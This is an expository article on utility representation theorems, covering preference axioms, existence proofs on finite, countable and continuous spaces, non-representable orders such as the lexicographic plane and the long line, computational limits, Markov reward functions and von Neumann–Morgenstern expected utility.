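# Utility representation of preferences: the axioms behind scalar reward functions, their reach and their computational cost

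## Preferences, utility functions and what a representation theorem says

A utility function assigns a number to each option that a person, a firm or a machine might face, with better options getting higher numbers. Many economic models describe people by such numbers, and designers of reinforcement learning systems (programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible) use numbers similarly to specify a system's goal. An observer can find out which of two options someone prefers, but cannot observe utility numbers directly. A representation theorem states that if someone's pairwise preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, then some utility function reproduces those preferences. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) tentatively traces the formal notion of a preference relation to Frisch in 1926, and the first analysis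 of when numbers can represent one to Wold in 1943.

### Preference relations

A person's preferences can be recorded with a questionnaire that has one question for every pair of options A and B. She answers that she prefers A, prefers B, or finds them equally good. Her preference relation, written ≽, is the record of her answers, where A ≽ B means that she regards A as at least as good as B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold, she is indifferent, written A ~ B. If only A ≽ B holds, her preference is strict, written A ≻ B. The relation does not record how strong a preference is, so someone who slightly prefers A and someone who loves A and hates B are both recorded as A ≻ B.

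A preference relation is complete if, for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. Osborne and Rubinstein reserve the name "preference relation" for relations with both properties, but the looser use is more convenient for studying what goes wrong without them.

Completeness and transitivity can each fail while the other holds. For example, a parent might count A as at least as good as B only when all her children do. Her relation is transitive but incomplete, because it doesn't rank options the children disagree about. If she switches to majority vote, the relation becomes complete but may no longer be transitive. If one child ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

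Whether a reasonable person must satisfy completeness depends on what a preference is. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically, since the chooser has to end up with something. Most philosophers instead take preferences to be judgements, and a person may have no judgement about some pairs of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

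The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone with the cycle A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A who holds C will trade it for B, trade B for A, and then pay a small sum to swap A for C. She ends up with C again but has less money. Temkin and others reply that different features may matter in different comparisons (speed for one pair of cars, safety for the next, beauty for the last), so the three preferences need not be transitive. Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means. Whoever is right, a utility function can represent only complete and transitive preferences, because the ordering of the real numbers is complete and transitive.

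### The finite case, by counting

A utility function u represents ≽ if A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), so the numbers reproduce every preference in the record and imply no others. Only complete and transitive relations have utility functions, because ≥ is itself complete (of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other) and transitive (if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z).

The converse also holds for a finite set of options, where every complete and transitive relation has a utility function. *Preference and Utility* (2018), a set of economics lecture notes, proves this by counting, for each option, how many options are no better than it. The number of options strictly worse than an option A, written s(A), works equally well.

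Suppose first that A ≽ B, and let Z be anything that B strictly beats. Transitivity gives A ≽ Z. If Z ≽ A also held, then combining it with A ≽ B would give Z ≽ B, which contradicts B ≻ Z. So A strictly beats Z. Since A strictly beats everything that B strictly beats, s(A) ≥ s(B).

Now suppose that A ≻ B. As before, A beats everything that B beats. A also beats B, and B does not beat itself, so s(A) is at least s(B) + 1.

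It remains to show that s(A) ≥ s(B) implies A ≽ B, which we do by proving the contrapositive. If A ≽ B fails, then B ≽ A by completeness, so B ≻ A and therefore s(B) > s(A). This completes the proof that s is a utility function. The proof uses finiteness only to ensure that each count is finite, and infinite sets need other methods.

Osborne and Rubinstein use the example A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D. Counting the options ranked below each one gives A, B, C and D the values 3, 1, 1 and 0. Their own proof instead gives 1 to the worst options, removes them, gives 2 to the worst of those left, and so on. They also offer a set of numbers chosen without any method. Every column below represents the same preferences.

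| Option | Options it strictly beats | Options no better than it, itself included | Layer | Osborne and Rubinstein's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | −17 |

The majority-vote cycle, A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A, has no utility function. Such a function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), but no number is greater than itself. Counting how many options each one beats gives each a score of 1, which would mean a three-way tie, but the relation contains no ties. A cycle like this can come from observed choices as well as from a questionnaire. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, obtains one from three choices, one from each pair, and shows that no complete and transitive relation can account for them.

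### Ordinal and cardinal utility

In the table, if utility counts the options strictly beaten, the step from B up to A is twice the step from D up to B (2 against 1). If utility counts the options that are no better, the step from B to A is half the step from D to B (1 against 2). We learn nothing about the person from either ratio, because an ordinal utility function represents only the order of the options.

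If u represents a preference relation, so does f(u) for any increasing function f, meaning one that gives larger outputs for larger inputs. This is because f(u(A)) ≥ f(u(B)) exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), which is exactly when A ≽ B. For example, applying 3u − 7 to the counts 3, 1, 1, 0 gives 2, −4, −4, −7, and cubing the counts gives 27, 1, 1, 0. Conversely, any two utility functions for the same relation differ only by an increasing transformation of the values they take.

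This freedom makes averages of ordinal utilities meaningless. If one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order but gives the second pair the higher average, 5 against 3.

In a cardinal utility function, the differences between utilities are meaningful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. An ordinal function records only this ranking. A cardinal function might assign 0 to Amsterdam, 3/4 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff, which places Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Such fractions usually come from preferences over lotteries. Here, she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

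The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as they do for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The permitted changes of scale have the form au + b, with a positive. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, for example, Bangkok must get 4. Squaring the utilities is not permitted, because on the scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, it would move Bangkok from 3/4 to 9/16. Cardinal utilities still don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may agree on all the figures, although one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

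### Utility for a whole outcome, reward for each step

An option can be of any size. It can be a holiday or a history, which is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as everything a robot sees and does in a day. A utility function over histories assigns one number to each whole history, while a reward function assigns a number to each step, and the value of the history is the sum of those numbers.

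Requiring utility to be a sum of rewards rules out some preferences that a utility function can represent. Suppose a history consists of two drinks, each of them tea or coffee, and the drinker likes variety. She is indifferent between tea-then-coffee and coffee-then-tea, and she prefers either to two teas or two coffees, which she ranks equally. A utility function that assigns 1 to the mixed histories and 0 to the others represents these preferences. A sum of rewards, with t for each tea and c for each coffee, cannot. Ranking a mixed history above two teas requires t + c > 2t, so c > t, but ranking it above two coffees requires t > c, and no pair of rewards satisfies both conditions.

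A reward that depends on the earlier drink avoids the problem. It gives 0 for the first drink, and 1 for the second if it differs from the first. But computing this reward requires remembering the first drink. In general, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out, a reward of this kind requires complete memory of the history, so a bounded agent may be unable to compute it. The usual reward in reinforcement learning is a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition (the latest pair of an observation and an action). Preferences must meet more conditions to be represented by a Markov reward than by a utility function over histories. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) identifies the additional constraints under which utility reduces to a plain sum of rewards.

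### What one can ask of a representation

For any preference relation, one can ask whether a utility function represents it (existence) and how much the function's values can change while still representing it (uniqueness). The classical theorems cover both questions, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's of 1944 for lotteries and Debreu's of 1954 for outcomes that are certain. They do not show whether an algorithm can compute the values, how much memory a description of the function needs, or how long it takes to find the best option once the function is known.

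These gaps can be easy to miss in the finite case, because the proof also gives a procedure for constructing the utility function. A proof for an infinite set may establish that a utility function exists without giving a way to evaluate it.

Descriptions of utility functions vary greatly in size, even when the functions are easy to evaluate. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a customer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. One could store her utility function as a table of 2,000 numbers or as the formula 50r − c + 1, which gives the same numbers when r is the row counted from the screen and c is the column counted from the left. Less regular preferences may have no such short formula.

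A shopper who can take or leave each of 50 items has 2⁵⁰ possible baskets, more than a quadrillion. Even if working out the utility of one basket takes only an instant, finding the best one can still take a very long time if the only way is to try them all.

### Algorithms, computability and hard problems

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person or machine can follow without judgement. For example, "Compare every pair of options and add one to the winner's tally" carries out the counting construction above.

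A function is computable if some algorithm returns its value for every input, with no limit on time or memory. Theorists define this precisely using the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states and an endless tape to write on. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) calls a decision rule computable if some Turing machine, whatever options it receives, eventually halts with the rule's answer. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a problem Gödel raised in a 1956 letter, that of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This is computable, since an algorithm can check all 2ⁿ candidate strings, but with n at 1,000 the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ends. No algorithm can solve certain other problems. Computational Complexity's *AI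 and Intro Theory* (2025) mentions one of them, deciding whether an arbitrary Turing machine started on a blank tape will ever halt.

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Multiplication is tractable because long multiplication takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. In Gödel's search, by contrast, adding a single symbol doubles the work. This definition of tractability is crude. Aaronson notes that it counts an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps as efficient but not one taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps, although the first would be far slower in practice. He still defends the definition, because it has matched practical experience often enough for theorists to be comfortable with it.

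For many problems, such as Sudoku, a solution is quick to check even if it is hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable algorithm for it would yield tractable algorithms for all problems of this kind. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities.

Nobody has found a tractable algorithm for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists, so the P versus NP question remains open as of early December 2026. Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of an algebraic analogue in November, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), nobody yet knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can count the solutions of such problems. Counting solutions is at least as hard as determining whether one exists. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium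 Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, covers the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations and announces nothing on P versus NP.

NP-hardness also describes a problem over all its instances, including the worst. Existing software solves or nearly solves many practical instances of the travelling salesman problem, so Computational Complexity treats a hardness proof as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

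## Existence proofs for certain outcomes, and where they stop

Counting how many options each option beats does not work on most infinite sets. If the options are the integers and larger is better, then 3 and 4 both beat infinitely many options, so counting does not rank 4 above 3. Giving the options unequal weights solves this problem for countable sets, which are sets whose members can all be put in a list x₁, x₂, x₃, …, each at a finite position. The integers are countable because the list 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … includes all of them. The rational numbers (the fractions) are also countable.

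### Countable sets

The nth option on the list gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, and u(x) is the total weight of the options strictly worse than x. The weights add up to at most 1, so u(x) is finite. The proof for finite sets then works with total weights in place of counts, so u is a utility function. Completeness and transitivity are therefore enough to guarantee a utility function on any countable set.

One can also go through the list and assign a number to one option at a time. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives each new option any number that preserves the preference order among the options numbered so far. Such a number always exists because there is another real number between any two. Ouwehand (2010), in *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma*, uses a fixed rule: the first option gets 1/2, and each later one gets the midpoint between its nearest neighbours so far. A new best option gets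 the midpoint between the highest value so far and 1, and a new worst option gets the midpoint between the lowest value so far and 0. The whole numbers, listed as above, get 1/2, 3/4, 1/4, 7/8, 1/8 and so on.

### The lexicographic order on the plane

On an uncountable set, such as the real numbers, a complete and transitive relation may have no utility function. The real numbers are uncountable because any list of infinite decimals leaves some out. For example, a decimal that differs from the nth entry in the nth digit, for every n, is not on the list.

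The standard counterexample is the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. Suppose a hospital ranks treatments by survival time and uses a comfort score only to break exact ties. If (a, b) denotes a treatment with survival time a and comfort b, then (a, b) ≻ (c, d) if a > c, or if a = c and b > d. This order is complete and transitive.

Suppose some function u represented the lexicographic order. For every real number a, (a, 2) is preferred to (a, 1), so u(a, 2) > u(a, 1), and the interval I(a) between these two values has positive length. If b > a, then (b, 1) is preferred to (a, 2), so u(b, 1) > u(a, 2), and I(b) lies entirely above I(a). The intervals for different values of a therefore never overlap.

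Every interval of positive length contains a rational number. Fix a list of the rationals and let r(a) be the first one on the list that falls in I(a). Since the intervals do not overlap, different values of a get different rationals. But there are uncountably many values of a and only countably many rationals, so no such u exists, continuous or not.

Suppes (1955) already mentions this counterexample in a review of *Decision Processes*, the volume in which the economist Gérard Debreu published his first theorem on the subject. But Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found a finance textbook by Fama and Miller claiming that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function over bundles of n goods. Varma points out that they do not guarantee one even for a single good. The points of a line can be paired one-to-one with the points of the plane, and any such pairing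 carries the lexicographic order over to the line, although the resulting preferences over amounts of a single good would be very strange.

The same order on pairs of rational numbers does have a utility function, because there are only countably many pairs. A formula shows how the intervals fit. List the rationals as q₁, q₂, q₃, …, and let s be an increasing function that squeezes all comfort scores into the range between 0 and 1. Then define

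u(qₙ, b) = (the sum of 2⁻ᵐ over all qₘ < qₙ) + 2⁻ⁿ s(b).

Each survival time qₙ gets an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, and the comfort score determines the position within it. If qₖ > qₙ, the sum for qₖ includes every term in the sum for qₙ and also 2⁻ⁿ, so even the least comfortable treatment with survival qₖ scores higher than the most comfortable one with survival qₙ. The formula requires only the set of survival times to be countable, so comfort can be any real number.

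*Representable Lexicographic Products* (Giarlotta, 2004) works out which lexicographic orders have utility functions. With finitely many attributes, each having at least two levels, every attribute except the last must have only countably many levels, and the last must have a utility function of its own. An order that compares a real number first and then breaks ties with a yes-or-no attribute therefore has no utility function. The proof above also shows this, because it used only two points on each vertical line.

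A lexicographic order over infinitely many attributes can have a utility function if each attribute has countably many levels. For example, the lexicographic order on endless sequences of 0s and 1s has the utility function Σ bₙ3⁻ⁿ, where bₙ is the nth entry. A 1 in place of a 0 at position n adds 3⁻ⁿ, and all the later positions together can offset at most half of that. There are uncountably many such sequences, so neither uncountability nor lexicographic ranking by itself rules out a utility function.

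### The exact condition

A complete and transitive relation has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set Q of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some q in Q satisfies x ≽ q ≽ y. Campión, Candeal and Induráin (2009), in *Semicontinuous Planar Total Preorders on Non-Separable Metric Spaces*, call such a relation order separable. The option q may be tied with x or y. If it had to lie strictly between them, the condition would wrongly exclude the whole numbers, since no whole number lies between 3 and 4.

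To construct the utility function, list Q as q₁, q₂, q₃, … and define

u(x) = (the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all qₙ ≺ x) − (the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all qₙ ≻ x).

Both sums are at most 1, so u(x) lies between −1 and 1. If x ≽ y, then every qₙ below y is also below x, and every qₙ above x is also above y. The first sum is therefore at least as large for x as for y, and the second is no larger, so u(x) ≥ u(y).

Suppose that x ≻ y, and take a qₙ with x ≽ qₙ ≽ y. If x ≻ qₙ, then 2⁻ⁿ counts towards the first sum for x but not for y, because qₙ is not below y. If x ~ qₙ, then qₙ ≻ y, so 2⁻ⁿ counts towards the second sum for y but not for x. Either way u(x) ≥ u(y) + 2⁻ⁿ, so u is a utility function.

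The second sum is needed when qₙ is tied with the better option. If the only options are x and y, with x ≻ y, and Q contains only x, the first sum is 0 for both. The second gives y a value of −1/2 and leaves x at 0.

For the converse, suppose a utility function u exists. For each pair of rationals r < s, put one option with utility between r and s into Q, if there is one. There are countably many such pairs, so Q is countable. If x ≻ z ≻ y for some z, there are rationals r and s with u(y) < r < u(z) < s < u(x), and the option chosen for r and s lies between x and y. The remaining case is a jump, a pair x ≻ y with nothing strictly between them. The utility intervals of different jumps do not overlap (counting tied options as one), and each contains a rational, so there are only countably many jumps. Adding the upper option of each jump completes Q.

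The lexicographic order on the plane fails the condition. Any q between (a, 2) and (a, 1) must have a as its first coordinate, so Q would need a separate member for every real number a.

### Debreu's theorem on continuous utility

Order separability can be hard to check directly. Debreu's theorem replaces it with assumptions about the space of options and about how preferences respond to small changes. These assumptions require a notion of closeness between options. A set of options is open if, for each option in it, the set also contains all options close enough to that one. A preference relation is topologically continuous if, for every option y, the set of options better than y and the set of options worse than y are both open. So if x ≻ y, anything close enough to x is also better than y.

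The lexicographic order on the plane is not topologically continuous. The pairs (1, 0), (1/2, 0), (1/3, 0), … are all preferred to (0, 1), but their limit (0, 0) is less preferred than (0, 1).

By Debreu's 1954 theorem, as stated in *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024), every complete, transitive and continuous preference relation on a second countable space has a continuous utility function. A space is second countable if every open set is a union of sets from one countable collection of open sets. In the plane, the discs with rational centres and rational radii form such a collection. The theorem's conclusion also holds if the space is separable and connected, a result that *On Non Representable Preferences* (Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso, 1993) credits to Eilenberg in 1941 as well as to Debreu. A space is separable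 if it has a countable subset with members in every non-empty open set, and connected if it is not the union of two disjoint non-empty open sets.

When the space is separable and connected, continuity lets us use D as the set Q. Suppose x ≻ y. By continuity, the options better than y form an open set containing x, and the options worse than x form an open set containing y. Together they cover the whole space, because any option that is not better than y is worse than x. Since the space is connected, the two sets must overlap. Their overlap is open, so it contains a member of D, which lies strictly between x and y.

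Connectedness cannot simply be dropped. Pairs of a real number and a yes-or-no tie-break, ordered lexicographically, give a counterexample when the intervals of the order are the basic open sets. The order is then continuous, and Giarlotta shows that the space is separable. But no utility function exists, because there is a jump between (a, no) and (a, yes) for each of the uncountably many real numbers a. However, according to *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, the theorem still holds for a separable space made up of countably many connected pieces.

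A utility function can exist even when preferences are not continuous. Suppose someone with a severe allergy finds all foods containing any peanut equally bad and all foods without peanut equally good. A function that assigns 1 to peanut-free foods and 0 to the others represents her preferences, although the smallest trace of peanut moves a food from 1 to 0. If preferences are continuous, the theorem provides a continuous utility function, which has a maximum on every closed and bounded set of bundles. A shopper with continuous preferences and a fixed budget therefore has a best affordable bundle.

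### The gap lemma

The function built from Q is often discontinuous, even for simple preferences. Suppose the options are amounts of money, more is better, and Q is the set of rationals. The amount itself is a continuous utility function, but the formula with two sums gives one that jumps by 2⁻ⁿ as the amount reaches qₙ from below and by another 2⁻ⁿ as it passes above qₙ. This second function is therefore discontinuous at every rational amount.

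Making the utility function continuous requires closing unnecessary gaps in its values. A gap is an interval of more than one point that lies between utility values, contains none, and cannot be extended without including one. In the table, square brackets include an endpoint and round brackets exclude it.

| Utility values in use | Gap | Values after moving the upper part down by 1 |
|---|---|---|
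| [0, 1) and [2, 3] | [1, 2) | [0, 2], with no gap |
| [0, 1) and (2, 3] | [1, 2] | [0, 2] without the point 1, with no gap |
| [0, 1] and [2, 3] | (1, 2) | Not allowed, since the options at 1 and 2 would be tied |

The gap lemma states that for any set S of real numbers there is a strictly increasing function g on S such that every gap in g(S) is an open interval, like the one in the last row. Ouwehand recounts that Debreu found an error in his 1954 proof ten years later and proved the lemma to correct it.

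Open gaps do not make a utility function discontinuous. A utility function is continuous if, for every number c, the options with utility above c form an open set and so do those with utility below c. If c is the utility of some option y, these sets are the options better than y and the options worse than y, which are open by assumption. If c falls in an open gap that starts at the utility of y, the options with utility above c are again those better than y.

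If c falls in the half-open gap [1, 2), no option has utility 1, so the options above c are those at least as good as an option z with utility 2. Topological continuity does not guarantee that this set is open, so the argument fails. After the gap lemma has removed such gaps, any other c within the range of the utilities has utility values arbitrarily close to it on both sides. The set of options above c is then a union of open sets, and is therefore open.

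Debreu's proof of the lemma took four pages. Ouwehand's is shorter because his midpoint rule leaves no avoidable gaps. Suppose that a countable set splits into a lower part A and an upper part B, that A has no best member or B has no worst one, and that a gap separates their values. Some a in A and b in B have values very close to the two edges of the gap. Some later option on the list must fall between a and b, and the first one to do so gets the midpoint of their values. That midpoint lies inside the gap, which is a contradiction. For a general set of real numbers, Ouwehand applies the rule to a countable subset that includes the endpoints of all jumps. Every other member gets the least upper bound of the values below it.

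The lemma is harder to extend to preferences with a threshold, where someone notices a difference only if it is large enough. Such a person prefers x to y if x's number exceeds y's by more than 1, so closing a gap may change which pairs are more than 1 apart. *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders* (Estevan, 2020) proves a version for bounded preferences that removes the half-open gaps while preserving the threshold.

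### The long line and larger spaces

In a metric space, every two options have a numerical distance between them. A metric space is separable exactly when it is second countable, so Debreu's theorem covers every separable metric space. The theorem cannot be extended to any non-separable metric space, because Estévez and Hervés proved in *On the existence of continuous preference orderings without utility representations* (1995) that every such space has a continuous preference relation that no utility function represents.

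The set of all bounded infinite sequences of numbers is non-separable if the distance between two sequences is the least upper bound of the gaps between them at each position. Any two different sequences of 0s and 1s are then at distance 1, and there are uncountably many of them, so no countable set has a member near each one. Campión and colleagues note that economists use spaces of this kind to study how resources are allocated over time or across uncertain states of the world.

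Arias de Reyna and colleagues prove the theorem using an order called the long line. It is built from the countable ordinals, which are like positions in a queue. After positions 0, 1, 2, … comes a position ω with all the finite positions ahead of it, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω + ω, and the queue continues from there. The countable ordinals are all the positions with only countably many others ahead of them. There are uncountably many of these positions. If there were only countably many, the next position after all of them would also have only countably many ahead of it, so it would already have been included. For the same reason, any countable set of these positions has another position beyond all its members. Putting a copy of the interval (0, 1) between each position and the next gives the long line.

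The stretch of the long line from 0 to any later point has the same order as the interval [0, 1], so it has a utility function, but the whole line does not. Suppose u represented the order on the whole line. Then there are points x₁, x₂, x₃, … whose utilities approach the least upper bound of all the utilities, or grow without limit if there is no bound. Some point p lies beyond all of these points. If the utilities are bounded, u(p) is at least the least upper bound, so any later point has a utility above that bound, which is impossible. If they are unbounded, u(p) would have to exceed every number, which is also impossible.

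Arias de Reyna and colleagues carry this order into a non-separable metric space by choosing uncountably many options that are all at least 3ε apart, for some fixed ε > 0. They assign a different one to each countable ordinal and draw a ball of radius ε around it. All options outside the balls are tied for worst. Inside the ball for ordinal α, the ranking rises continuously from the worst level at the edge to position α of the long line at the centre. Nearby options have nearby ranks, so the preference relation is continuous, but no utility function represents it because the centres go up through all the countable ordinals.

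The preferences economists usually assume on such spaces can still have utility functions. Monteiro proved in 1987 that a continuous preference relation on a path-connected space (one where a continuous path joins any two options) has a utility function exactly when some countable set of options bounds it, so that every option lies between two members of the set. For example, a planner might have continuous preferences over bounded income streams and never rank a stream below another that pays no more in any period. The constant streams paying …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … per period bound her preferences, so she has a utility function even though the space is not separable.

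The lexicographic plane fails for a different reason from the long line. Every point in it lies between two pairs of the form (n, 0), with n an integer, but the plane has too many separate intervals to fit into the real numbers. Campión and colleagues deduce from Monteiro's theorem that a continuous preference relation on a path-connected metric space cannot fail in this way. They also show that every non-separable connected metric space has preferences that do fail in this way if only half of topological continuity is required, for example that the options better than y form an open set for every y.

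Beardon, Candeal, Herden and colleagues (2002), in *The non-existence of a utility function …*, classified all the failures. After merging tied options, they found that an order has no utility function if and only if it belongs to at least one of four classes:

- Long chains contain a copy of the countable ordinals, in their usual order or reversed.
- Planar chains contain a copy of some part of the lexicographic plane that has no utility function.
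- Aronszajn-like chains are built around an Aronszajn chain, an uncountable order that is not long and in which every part that has a utility function is countable.
- Souslin chains have no uncountable collection of non-overlapping open intervals, but also no countable subset with a member in every non-empty open interval.

*The representability number of a chain* (Giarlotta, 2005) restates the classification without a separate Souslin class and notes that the usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether Souslin chains exist. *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) had shown that lexicographically ordered vectors of numbers can represent any complete and transitive ordering.

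### Are the failures artefacts of the model?

One reply to these examples is that real agents never face uncountably many options. Anything an agent can describe has a finite description in some alphabet, and one can list all finite descriptions, shortest first. The describable options are therefore countable, and every complete and transitive relation on them has a utility function. This rules out all four classes, since they contain only uncountable orders.

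Taken literally, the lexicographic order on the plane is also unlikely to describe anyone's preferences. If survival time were measured to infinitely many digits, two treatments would almost never tie, so comfort would almost never matter. A hospital that cares about comfort presumably rounds survival times to days or months, and the order on rounded times has a utility function. Liu (2019), in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism*, recommends some realism about concepts when judging the highly idealised assumptions of Bayesian decision theory, and the same attitude seems right here.

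The reply is correct that a utility function exists, but the difficulty remains when the options are countable or even finite. Suppose the hospital records survival over thirty years to the nearest second, which gives about 950 million levels. Each level needs its own interval of utilities for the comfort scores, and the intervals cannot overlap. At least one level must therefore fit its whole comfort scale into roughly a billionth of the total range of utility, and rounding errors larger than that would erase or reverse preferences about comfort. As survival is measured more finely, the smallest interval shrinks towards zero, and the non-existence proof covers the limiting case. When a preference relation has no utility function on the plane, its finite versions may therefore need very precise numbers.

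Countability guarantees only that an ordinal utility function exists, not that it has a particular form or that an algorithm can compute it. Suppose a patient faces lotteries over full recovery, partial recovery and death, with rational probabilities. She first minimises the probability of death and then, among equally safe lotteries, maximises the probability of full recovery. There are countably many such lotteries, so a utility function represents her preferences over them. But no assignment of numbers to the three outcomes lets probability-weighted averages represent these preferences. She prefers certain partial recovery to any lottery that gives full recovery with probability p < 1 and death with probability 1 − p. As p approaches 1, the lottery's average approaches the number for full recovery, so the number for partial recovery would have to be at least as high, even though she prefers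 full recovery.

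## Existence proofs for lotteries: expected utility

The patient who minimises her risk of death before considering anything else has a utility function over lotteries with rational probabilities, but it cannot be an average of the utilities of outcomes. If the probabilities can be any real numbers, she has no utility function, for the same reason that the lexicographic order on the plane has none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences can be represented by such an average. They wanted numerical utilities for their theory of games and, according to Levin's *Choice under Uncertainty* (2006), saw this result as something of a side note.

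A lottery p gives each outcome x a probability p(x). If u assigns a number to each outcome, the expected utility of p is U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x), the probability-weighted average of these numbers. The mixture αp + (1 − α)q gives each outcome x the probability αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x). One can run it in two stages, by selecting p with probability α and q otherwise, and then running the selected lottery. The notation treats the two-stage draw and the equivalent single draw as the same lottery, so it cannot represent a preference for two stages because of the extra suspense. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a separate axiom.

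### The four axioms

The vNM axioms apply to all lotteries p, q and r:

- Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: if 0 < α ≤ 1, then p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.
- Archimedean axiom: if p ≽ q ≽ r, then αp + (1 − α)r ~ q for some α from 0 to 1.

Completeness and transitivity mean the same as before, except that the person must now rank every pair of lotteries, not just every pair of outcomes.

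To see why independence is appealing, suppose the wheel gives r with probability 1 − α whatever she chooses. Her choice between p and q matters only if the wheel lands elsewhere, so she may as well choose as if r were not there. Levin points out that this reasoning doesn't work for bundles of goods. Someone can prefer two Cokes to two Twinkies without preferring two Cokes and a Twinkie to one Coke and two Twinkies, even though averaging each of the first two options with a bundle of two Cokes and two Twinkies gives the second two. She consumes everything in a bundle and may like some goods better together, whereas a lottery never gives her both p and r.

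The Archimedean axiom excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. If getting $10 is better than getting nothing, and getting nothing is better than being killed, then some gamble between getting $10 and being killed must be exactly as good as getting nothing. Many people say they would refuse any such gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny risk of being killed. That is good evidence about how people behave, but it does not show that refusing to cross would be irrational.

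### The proof for finitely many outcomes

The vNM theorem states that a preference relation over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when U(p) ≥ U(q). Deriving u from the axioms is the harder direction.

Since there are finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. If b ~ w, independence makes all lotteries equally good, and any constant u works. Suppose instead that b ≻ w, and let B(s) be the lottery that gives b with probability s and w otherwise.

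A higher chance of b is always better. B(0.9) and B(0.5) can be compared using 100 equally likely tickets. Fifty give b under both lotteries, ten give w under both, and the other forty give b under B(0.9) but w under B(0.5). By independence she can ignore the sixty tickets on which the lotteries agree, so she prefers B(0.9) because she prefers b to w on the other forty. In general, if s > t, then B(s) mixes b, with weight s − t, with some lottery r, and B(t) mixes w, with the same weight, with the same r. Since she prefers b to w, independence gives B(s) ≻ B(t).

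Every outcome x satisfies b ≽ x ≽ w, so the Archimedean axiom gives a probability s such that B(s) ~ x. This s is unique, because a higher chance of b would be better than x and a lower chance would be worse. We define u(x) to be s, so u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.

Next, we can replace each outcome x in any lottery p with the lottery B(u(x)), one outcome at a time. Each replacement swaps x for something equally good and leaves the rest of the lottery unchanged, so by independence the person is indifferent between the lotteries before and after it. Once every outcome has been replaced, only b and w are possible, and the probability of b is Σ p(x)u(x), which is U(p). By transitivity, p ~ B(U(p)).

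It follows that p ≽ q exactly when B(U(p)) ≽ B(U(q)). Since a higher chance of b is better, this happens exactly when U(p) ≥ U(q), which completes the proof. The proof uses the Archimedean axiom only for the certain outcomes b, x and w, so Osborne and Rubinstein assume it only for certain outcomes.

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose a second patient also faces full recovery, partial recovery and death, but is willing to take some risks. She finds partial recovery exactly as good as a 90% chance of full recovery and a 10% chance of death. Her utilities are then 1 for full recovery, 0.9 for partial recovery and 0 for death. Her doctor offers two treatments she has never considered.

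| Treatment | Full recovery | Partial recovery | Death | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86 |
| Medication | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.875 |

If she satisfies the axioms, she must choose the medication. Surgery is as good to her as an 86% chance of full recovery and a 14% chance of death, and medication is as good to her as an 87.5% chance of full recovery and a 12.5% chance of death.

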